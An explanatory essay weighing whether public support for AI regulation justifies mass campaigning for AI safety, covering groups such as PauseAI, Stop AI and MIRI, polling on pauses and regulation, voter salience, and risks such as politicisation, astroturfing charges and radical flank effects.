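# Does public support for AI regulation justify mass campaigning for AI safety?

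## What is the case for taking AI safety to the public?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Polls have shown for years that most people in the United States and Britain want governments to regulate AI, and that many would slow it or stop it for a time. Some advocates conclude that people in the field should organise this support behind a pause, a halt to training more capable AI systems, usually through an international treaty. Many policy specialists would rather keep working quietly with officials, because they think mass campaigning would make AI a partisan issue, discredit the experts whom legislators now listen to, and produce bad law.

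Campaigners call these two approaches the outside game and the inside game. People playing the inside game seek change through access and expertise. They advise officials, draft bills, or take jobs at AI companies and argue for caution there. People playing the outside game seek change through public pressure, using protests, mass lobbying, media campaigns and electoral threats. In 2025 Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices (Transformer, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). On 20 October 2026 a coalition that included National Nurses United and the Women's March held a national walkout, called by Irreplaceable, under the slogan "Freeze AI Now" (Irreplaceable, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), the protesters also wanted Congress to write more thoughtful rules. The outside game can also be polite,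 as when a voter writes a courteous letter to a member of Congress.

The field began by trying to influence insiders because, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, most people who heard about extinction from AI took it for science fiction. The field also drew technical people, who were happier writing papers than protesting, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) adds that they worried they wouldn't be taken seriously.

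### The campaigners and their demands

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now its largest single funder, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, the most capable systems, until developers can build it safely and under democratic control. The group sees two ways to achieve this. Governments could sign a treaty, or campaigners could persuade one of the companies on which the whole chip supply depends (Nvidia, TSMC or ASML) to stop, either directly or through a government with leverage over them.

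PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who came to AI from research on animal welfare, founded it and runs it from Berkeley. According to its recruiting notice, *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, it seeks federal and state safeguards as well as the treaty. It makes the argument from popularity when it describes its members as belonging to "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI". In a fundraising profile, however, it has a more modest aim than a pause. It predicts that most of its good effects will come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without seeming extreme, so that moderate safety measures become easier to pass.

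Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after a quarrel over tactics in PauseAI, a group both had taken part in. They wanted civil disobedience that broke the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, and gives mass job loss as a reason alongside extinction. In February 2025 its members blocked the gates of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and one organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, later stood trial on charges that included trespassing, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

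The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, had long worked on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, before it turned to the public. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, it made public communication and policy change its top priority because its staff had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development. A strategy statement the following month, MIRI (2024), set the aim of convincing major powers to shut down that development worldwide. MIRI's main audience is still policymakers. It addresses the public because elected politicians want to please their constituents, and it leaves protests to others.

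### Elmore's argument

Elmore set out her case for the outside game in 2023. She argued that the field was neglecting half of the available tactics, so the first few people to try them could expect to achieve a great deal. Organising was also cheap (she was raising money for little beyond her own salary), and it needed different skills from research, so it would not compete for the same recruits. As examples of successful campaigns, she cited the National Woman's Party on votes for women, the temperance movement on the prohibition of alcohol, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving on the drinking age of 21.

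She granted that it is hard to prove that a campaign caused the change that followed. Her list is also weak evidence because it includes only campaigns that won. One of her examples is Prohibition, which Americans repealed after thirteen years because they came to regret the law the movement had asked for.

The main argument is that public support helps legislators act on AI. A member of Congress who privately worries about AI still faces an industry with money and lobbyists. Calls, letters and polls give that member a reason to act and help them resist the lobbyists, so advocates have to concede less of a bill. Elmore expected public pressure to work on companies too. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, had to worry that developers would refuse it access. She thought that enough public suspicion would make developers beg to be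 tested. She also saw bureaucratic delay as a benefit. US agencies take an average of 3.4 years to finish the environmental assessments that the law requires before certain construction projects, and a delay of a few years matters a lot to anyone who expects disaster within five.

Elmore did not want the inside game to stop. Her model was animal advocacy, her former field, where the Good Food Institute could welcome Tyson Foods' investment in a meat-substitute start-up while the Humane League attacked the meat producer on social media. Companies make welfare commitments more readily when the alternative is worse publicity, and more radical activists make the negotiators look reasonable. Whether they do so reliably is a question about the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's extreme groups do to its moderate ones. Elmore also thought that the inside game on its own confuses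 the public, because most people do not expect someone who believes a technology could kill everyone to take a job building it.

Advocates demand a pause because people understand it. "Align AI" needs a long explanation, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything, including rules that suit the companies. A pause is hard to misread in a harmful way. It appeals to people worried about jobs or misinformation as well as to those worried about extinction, and it shifts the burden of proof, so that companies must show their systems are safe before they build them. Elmore was not worried that the slogan lacks detail. In her view, advocates tell lawmakers what a law should achieve, and specialists work out the text.

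She was more worried about two other dangers. The first was politicisation. If Donald Trump announced that he wanted to pause AI, she wrote, his opponents might start to favour racing ahead. Her only real remedy was a broad coalition, and she argued that AI would become a partisan issue whatever advocates did. The second was that if a pause limited computing power while researchers kept finding better training methods, the first large training run afterwards could produce a sudden jump in AI ability. One answer she suggested was to raise the permitted computing power in controlled, scheduled steps.

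By June 2026 Elmore thought that events had vindicated her. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls that AI safety experts in Berkeley told her three years earlier that a pause was nearly impossible. They said that voters did not care enough, that extinction was too weird for a mass movement, and that nobody could halt technical progress. She cites four developments in response. She writes that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion or guns as an issue. Mitt Romney, the former senator and presidential candidate, had just called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". The White House had used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's leading model, which she counts as a partial pause. And a former White House AI czar, who a year before had wanted to "let the private sector cook", had endorsed an article that called for an immediate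 stop if the AI companies' own warnings were true.

She thinks the experts erred because people judge what is acceptable by the culture around them and then forget that they ever judged otherwise. She remembers adults who found gay marriage unthinkable in 2000 and now believe they always supported it. If her examples hold, they are a strong reply to "politically impossible", because they show that confident forecasts about the limits of politics proved wrong within three years. They are much weaker evidence for campaigning. AI systems became far more capable over the same three years, and that alone might have frightened voters and senators. Her most dramatic example, the export controls, came from the executive branch, which can act without a mass movement.

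### The argument from candour

Other advocates defend bold demands for reasons that have little to do with popularity. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour described an argument they kept hearing from colleagues. According to this argument, stopping the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) would be best but is infeasible, and advocates who ask for it lose credibility on feasible measures. So they ask only for feasible measures and stay silent about the rest.

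Leahy and Alfour call this lying, since it predictably leaves listeners with a false belief about what the speaker thinks. They also call it bad strategy, because people who keep quiet about views outside the Overton window help keep the window where it is. Their example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Many safety advocates praised these policies in public while privately believing that a saner world would stop AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, could then present a moratorium as the most extreme of the extreme positions, and Leahy and Alfour were often told that they spoke for a minority.

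Readers objected, and they were right on the narrow point that people can ask for less than they want without deceiving anyone. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15, provided they don't misstate their preference when it comes up. Likewise, someone can think that an ideal society would pause but that company policies are the best thing to ask for in this one. Another reader wondered whether most staff at the companies and the large funders even held the belief that Leahy and Alfour accused them of hiding. If they didn't, their silence was ordinary disagreement.

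The complaint that still stands is about misleading by omission, and a third reader gave a good example. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a Senate committee pressed him in May 2023 for his worst fear, he spoke of causing "significant harm to the world". MIRI based its communications on the same complaint. In its view, many organisations agree with it in private but water the message down in public, which leaves room for somebody to be blunt.

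However, advocates can also be frank in private meetings with politicians, and Leahy now spends much of his effort on such meetings. As executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, he briefs lawmakers and urges governments to make creating superintelligence a crime, according to Democracy Now!

### Speaking plainly to the people who decide

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), head of the French think tank CeSIA, takes roughly this position between the camps. He agrees with the campaigners that the field has enough policy ideas and too little advocacy, and that it should name catastrophic risk openly. But he focuses on the about 100 people who set the direction of AI policy worldwide and the 1,000 or so advisers, officials and journalists around them. He estimates that most of this group have never had one serious conversation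 about the subject. He thinks public pressure matters too, but he concentrates on policymakers' beliefs because he thinks that work has barely started.

Segerie bases his claim that advocacy is neglected on a 2025 estimate by Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. Green-Lowe estimated that US organisations working on AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Segerie would like equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. Both men have a stake in the question, and Segerie acknowledges his.

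Segerie's evidence for silence comes from 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. A search for exact words found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. That method misses anyone who describes the danger in other terms, and a reader who had an AI model check every submission found that 108, about 7%, raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie accepted the correction. A second look found about nine submissions that speak of extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence, and he kept the narrower claim that fewer than 1% do.

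Low numbers could mean that few of these organisations believe in the risk, so Segerie's better evidence for self-censorship is a story from his own work. About ten groups, most of which had signed an earlier call for limits on AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk because the groups feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. CeSIA had also removed the page on risks from its website to look more institutional, which Segerie now regards as a mistake.

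The argument is weakest on whether persuaded officials will act. A professional policy advocate and former corporate lobbyist who replied to Segerie agreed with most of the essay but doubted this part, saying that it is very hard to change what US policymakers believe if neither donors nor the public want what the advocate is asking for. Elmore makes the same point about legislators, and it means that public support matters even when the aim is to persuade officials.

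### The argument from popularity

Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is broadly popular and that "it's our job to tap into that popularity and channel it into action". Getting from there to a case for mass campaigning takes more than a poll. The following is a reconstruction, since no campaigner sets the argument out in quite this form:

1. Most people want AI restrained.
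2. Campaigners can turn that wish into political pressure.
3. Campaigning will not destroy the support it draws on.
4. The resulting policy will be better than quiet work would get.

Campaigners do not think that popularity is enough. PauseAI holds that most people already want AI slowed down, and blames the absence of a pause on competition between companies and countries, and on a lack of urgency. If that is right, public support has not yet moved governments enough, and organisers have to supply what is missing. Elmore's worry about Trump is that campaigning could spoil the support it depends on. PauseAI US would count moderate laws as a success, so the comparison between campaigning and quiet work does not depend on anyone signing a treaty.

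The argument from candour does not depend on any of these steps. If Leahy and Alfour are right, an advocate who wants AI development to stop should say so even where polls show that the public disagrees.

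## How strong is public support, and will people act on it?

There is good evidence that most people want AI restrained, though many want something milder than a pause. There is much less evidence that they will do anything about it.

### What people told pollsters in autumn 2026

In September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% said they were very concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The poll also found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% disagreed. This is a strong result because the question included a drawback and the university has no obvious stake in the answer.

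*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports similar views from a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes the result more trustworthy than one from internet volunteers. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, in a poll that two Harris companies ran for a Harvard research centre. The title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that concern was growing in Britain too.

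American Democrats and Republicans agree more about the aims of AI policy than about whether AI is developing too fast. Most people in both parties told the AP and NORC that the government should keep AI under human control, but about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In July, YouGov had found a smaller gap on a similar question, with 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans agreeing. We can't conclude from two polls by different firms that the parties moved apart over the summer, though it would be worth asking the same question again.

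Agreement also weakens when pollsters ask who should regulate AI. In late 2025 Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. But those voters split almost evenly over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. The Harvard question avoided this dispute by calling the agency bipartisan, which few people would object to.

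Trust may explain part of the difficulty. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found, using a 2023 national survey, that people who trust government are more supportive of AI regulation, while people who trust AI companies are less supportive. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about four in ten Americans told the AP and NORC that they trusted neither political party on AI. Distrust of the companies helps campaigners, but distrust of politicians could hurt them once they propose a particular law.

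### How the question changes the answer

Most people have given AI policy little thought, so small changes in wording can change their answers a lot. Early in 2023, pollsters at Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, asked a similar question without that phrase, and 48% expected more good than harm. The second question also offered a wider range of answers, so the phrase may not account for the whole difference.

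The same survey is a useful baseline for views on a pause, because Rethink Priorities wanted to know whether earlier polls had exaggerated support. YouGov had found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research. One version of its question told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter calling for a pause, which may have nudged them to agree. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed. From the answers of 2,444 adults, it estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed one. Support was seven to ten points lower with the more neutral wording, but supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one. One of YouGov's versions included a short statement of the opposing view, and 60% still supported the pause, so leaving out a counter-argument does not always matter much.

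Support for other causes has proved much softer. One poll found that almost half of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, but researchers who replicated the work found support close to 15%. One of those researchers thought support for an AI pause would hold up better. Most people eat the products of factory farms, so they would have to give something up under a ban, and many also feel they ought to disapprove of such farms. They have less to lose from an AI pause and feel less social pressure to favour one.

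A poll's sponsor matters too, because a group that wants a certain answer can choose the question. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him a top target. Voters in both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. Few people would side with the billionaires if asked that way. However, only half of these voters thought AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than in the AP-NORC poll, so a sympathetic sponsor does not guarantee a high number.

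### Regulation is more popular than a pause

Public support for the policies campaigners want can depend on which alternative a poll offers. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves such systems safe. This is close to what PauseAI wants. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

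The survey's wording somewhat favored standards, so their 78% to 8% win over no regulation is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. The institute told voters what the standards would do, such as stopping people from using AI to make biological weapons, but described the no-regulation option only as leaving users responsible for anything illegal. It also recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join.

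Agree-or-disagree questions make a pause look more popular, because people tend to agree with a reasonable statement when they are offered no alternative. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Taken literally, that is a pause on the systems campaigners fear most, and it drew about four times as much support as the ban did when respondents could choose mandatory standards instead.

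When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The highest figure for a halt comes from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would also ban superintelligence. Voters asked about a single bill can't choose a milder one, and they may like the pause more than the ban, or the reverse.

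| Poll | What people could choose instead of a halt | Share for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Not backing the bill | 68% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Opposing a pause, or staying neutral | 51% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

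PauseAI US overstates public support when it refers to "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI". About 70% want AI at least slowed down, and most would accept a halt if the only alternative were doing nothing. But only about 20% to 30% choose a halt when they are also offered a milder restriction.

The relevant figure depends on what legislators would do instead of a pause. If Congress is choosing between a pause and no law, that figure is the 63%, and campaigners can fairly claim a majority. But their opponents could then draw away much of that majority by offering safety standards. Campaigners who would be content with standards might welcome that.

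### How much voters care

A voter's opinion on an issue puts little pressure on politicians if the voter decides on other grounds. Salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, is low for AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. While 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, only 6% put AI among their two top issues. The title slightly overstates this result, since voters can care about AI without ranking it in their top two. Three months later, the poll for Bores's organisation put AI last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. That result is hard to dismiss because the organisation had every reason to want AI to rank higher.

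Neither poll gives much support to Elmore's claim that Americans rank AI danger above abortion or guns. She could still be right on some measure. But abortion and guns also tend to get small shares when voters can name only one or two issues, so AI could overtake both and still decide few votes. AI looks more important when polls ask about one issue at a time. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. This doesn't show how voters rank AI against other issues, because they can call any number of issues urgent.

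Concern that AI could threaten human survival has probably grown a good deal since 2023, even allowing for differences in wording. In a YouGov poll that year, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Quinnipiac has since found that 73% are concerned about human survival, though its question used the softer phrase "potentially threaten". Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 72% of Americans worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. That figure is less comparable with Quinnipiac's, because people can find a danger serious when a pollster mentions it and seldom think about it otherwise.

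Salience can also rise suddenly. Jain compares AI with abortion before 2022. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. If AI follows that pattern, a disaster or a wave of layoffs would raise its salience more than any campaign, and campaigners would be most useful if they already had members and a clear demand by then.

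### Which messages move people

In the meantime, campaigners can try to make people care more. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction, the obvious message for AI safety groups, is a poor choice. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect an unprecedented danger with their own lives.

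In a test of messages, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four statements about AI and chose the most and least compelling statement in each set. There were 18 statements in total, three on each of six themes. Jobs ranked as the most compelling theme, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last.

The experiment measured which statements people preferred, not whether they acted on them. It also compared the themes only with one another, so a message about extinction might still move people to act, just less than one about jobs. Each theme had only three statements, so one clumsy statement can lower the whole theme's result, and the researchers say this happened to the mental health theme. Jobs was the winning theme, but people in focus groups who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

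People are also poor judges of what will motivate them. When Ganga Shreedhar and two colleagues asked people what kind of climate message would motivate them, people said a gentle, polite one. But when the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent messages and direct instructions did better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. A blunt message about AI might likewise work better in a real campaign than surveys suggest.

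A trial of 3,467 British adults came closer to real behaviour by measuring how willing they were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, ran the trial in March 2026, having outlined experiments on messages about AI in a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act against extinction.

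More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is the best evidence that ordinary people will act on AI if asked. But the participants had just read about AI's harms, unlike most people a campaigner approaches. The figure also covers everyone in the trial, so we can't tell from it which harm persuaded people to sign.

Extinction came last in both experiments, which used different methods in two countries, so the result probably holds for stated willingness to act. This is awkward for groups that exist because of extinction risk. They could campaign on jobs or data centres and hope that the resulting law also covers the dangers that worry them most, but if they hid their real motive, Leahy and Alfour's objection would apply. The broad coalition Elmore prefers avoids this problem, because each member can campaign on what it believes.

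### The gap between signing up and signing

The largest of the three experiments compared what people said they would do with what they did. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about the effects of automation and AI on the economy, or to read nothing. They then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

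As expected, the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points, while the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on it.

A campaigner's message would resemble the pessimistic statement, which did not measurably reduce people's potential to mobilise. Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces that potential is therefore too broad as a warning to campaigners. But the statement did not measurably increase it either, which is more troubling because campaigners need people to act. It changed only people's views, and the effect on policy views had gone when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. However, one statement from an invented politician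 is weak evidence about the effect of a long campaign, and this one concerned jobs and the economy in 2024, before the alarms of 2026.

Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% went to the website and signed, or about one in fourteen of those who said they would. Campaigners should therefore be wary of surveys that only ask people whether they would act. Still, the researchers calculate that 3% of the American population would be 6.8 million signatures, if everyone could be reached as easily as people already taking a survey. Just over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, which asked for policies that both promote AI and protect workers, and 36% chose the pessimistic one.

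### From opinion to the street in Britain

Most people in Britain want AI regulated, but far fewer seem to treat it as a leading concern. In one survey, 89% wanted an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in June 2025 people in five countries, including about 2,000 in Britain, ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They give no British percentage, but the 6% of American voters who put AI in their top two concerns is a rough guide.

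People's willingness to act depends on what they are asked to do. The 43% who promised to sign a petition were American, German and Italian, but more than a quarter of the British adults in Social Change Lab's trial actually signed one. In February 2026, around 300 people marched in London in what PauseAI UK described as the largest protest yet to focus only on the risks of AI. That is roughly one in 180,000 of Britain's approximately 55 million adults. Half of the marchers represented Pull the Plug, a group concerned with harms that AI already causes, leaving about 150 for PauseAI.

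These figures come from different samples, two of them from other countries. Nobody followed the same people from a survey to a petition to a march, so we can't use the figures to estimate what share of supporters will protest. The small march doesn't prove that the 89% are insincere, because marching takes a day and most people never do it for any cause. Writing a letter or signing a petition takes a few minutes, and the gap between opinion and action looks much smaller there. Campaigners will probably reach numbers that a legislator notices sooner through these small acts than through marches.

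## Could mass campaigning set AI safety policy back?

Mass campaigning might get many people to write letters and sign petitions and still make AI policy worse. Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks it probably would. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argues that building a popular movement would endanger the field's two political assets, genuine public support and credibility as experts. He urges funders to stay away from it.

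### Demands that go out of date

Members of a movement judge its progress by whether it gets what it asked for, so they tend to treat a change of demand as a betrayal. Leicht thinks AI safety can't offer them a stable demand, because the rules that would reduce the danger change with the technology. If campaigners had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, or a limit of 10^25 arithmetic operations on a training run, he thinks their demand would be unworkable today. Campaigners also can't measure whether a law is working, because nobody can count extinctions that didn't happen. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths.

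His example of a movement that could not change its demand is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. The campaign united people with very different grievances behind one policy, and UKIP, which had pressed for the referendum, did badly afterwards. But Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, has since gathered many of the same voters behind a new party, Reform UK, whose main issue is immigration.

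Campaigners don't have to demand a technical threshold. PauseAI wants a halt until developers can build AI safely, a demand that has not gone out of date, and Elmore would leave the drafting to specialists. But Leicht points out that if politicians hear only that voters want AI regulated, they can pass an irrelevant law and take the credit. To guard against this, campaigners would need specialists whom their members trust to judge bills.

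Others accept that a pause is a clear demand but think it is the wrong one. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, compared AI campaigners with British opponents of housebuilding. Those opponents rarely say they are against houses. They ask for affordable homes, local consent and protection for the countryside, and these conditions stop many homes from being built. AI safety advocates could likewise ask for independent audits and proof of safety before release. These demands sound reasonable, and a company with a dangerous model could not meet them. The AI Policy Institute's finding that voters prefer mandatory standards to a ban supports Clare's argument.

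Clare's critics replied that opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had attacked those technologies openly and done well. They also pointed to Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025 and, in their view, made a target of 2050 look moderate. Another critic feared that new standards would persuade the public that someone had dealt with the problem. The disagreement matters less for people who would be happy with strict standards than for those who want development to stop. If people in the second group chose conditions because no company could meet them, and didn't say so, they would be doing what Leahy and Alfour call lying.

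### Capture by more popular causes

Most people who want AI restrained are not mainly concerned about extinction, so a movement large enough to matter would have to recruit people worried about jobs, electricity bills, children or the power of technology companies. Leicht expects these causes to take over the movement. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raised the related fear that people with economic or moral objections to AI would hijack a temporary pause and make it permanent.

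Leicht's main example is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. Sanders's office presented it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The text, Sanders (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop anyone from building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that

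- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public;
- keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment;
- let local communities reject them, deny them subsidies and make them create union jobs.

Only one of these conditions concerns the safety of AI systems themselves. Companies could also still train new models in existing data centres, so the bill would slow AI development without pausing it. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (April 2026) adds that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective" and has no plan for a treaty. The bill does ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, but Leicht doubts that the ban would last long. In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), he argues that an American pause without a treaty is worse than no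 pause, because chips, money and researchers would move to countries where US voters have no say. He expects politicians facing an election to pass the easy domestic part and put off the treaty.

The bill's supporters also disagree about its purpose. *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026), from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, gives rising energy bills as its main reason for supporting the bill. The Senate text requires federal reviewers to make sure that AI products do not threaten "the future of humanity". When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine co-sponsors, her office's announcement paraphrased this condition, replacing that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". She spoke of "existential harm", but her examples were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

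Sanders himself moved the other way in September, when he and Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, defined partly as a system able to plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before companies could deploy such systems. This is much closer to what AI safety campaigners want than the data centre bill was, although Leicht's argument predicted drift in the opposite direction over the preceding six months. But this is evidence about only one senator, not a whole movement. Sanders had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known figures, at its offices in February, and that conversation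 may have influenced his views more than a coalition did.

Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks that staying out of politics won't protect the AI safety movement. He told Transformer (*The AI safety movement needs normies*, April 2026) that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the law. If the AI safety community avoids politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out". This is a good answer to the fear of being a junior partner in a coalition, since a junior partner has more influence than a group that stays out, but it doesn't address the fear that the coalition will pass something harmful. To guard against that, safety groups would have to be willing to oppose their allies' bill, and that is easier to promise before the bill has a majority.

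### When organised support looks fake

When 5,000 people call a senator's office about AI, the senator cares less about their votes than about the many other voters who may feel the same way. Leicht worries that funded organising would destroy the value of those calls as evidence. Opponents would accuse campaigners of astroturfing, which means passing off an organised, funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling, and legislators might then discount even callers whom nobody had organised. He believes the opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025 persuaded senators because they thought it was genuine. He also reports that senior Trump administration officials already watch where safety groups get their money and dismiss advice they can trace to the field's major funders.

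A group that names its donors and organises openly is not astroturfing, though the charge would be easy to make against PauseAI because it has received money from the Future of Life Institute. Legislators can also compare what callers say with polls that campaigners did not fund. One such poll, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, found that 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Leicht gives no case of a legislator who dismissed constituents because someone had organised them. His worry is reasonable and strongly supports publishing campaign groups' accounts, but it is a weak argument against organising at all.

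### Will moderate groups suffer or gain?

Few people outside the field can tell one AI safety organisation from another, and some of the researchers and protesters share donors. Leicht therefore expects opponents to blame the experts for the protesters' worst moments. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, has had some experience of this. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down.

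The radical flank effect can also be positive, as Elmore expects. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. When people read about a faction that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, they saw the moderate faction as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more, even though its description was the same. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. PauseAI has a radical agenda but uses lawful tactics, so this evidence suggests it would do little to increase support for moderate groups. Stop AI's blockades might do more. However, the experiments did not test how people respond when lobbyists tell them that the radical and moderate factions are the same.

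Insulate Britain may be a case of the positive effect. Its members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked them for it, and the group itself said its direct action had failed. Yet Cathy Rogers, a research consultant who works with Social Change Lab, told Transformer that the Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, and that more moderate groups then won policy changes. British energy prices also rose steeply around the same time, which gave politicians another reason to care about insulation.

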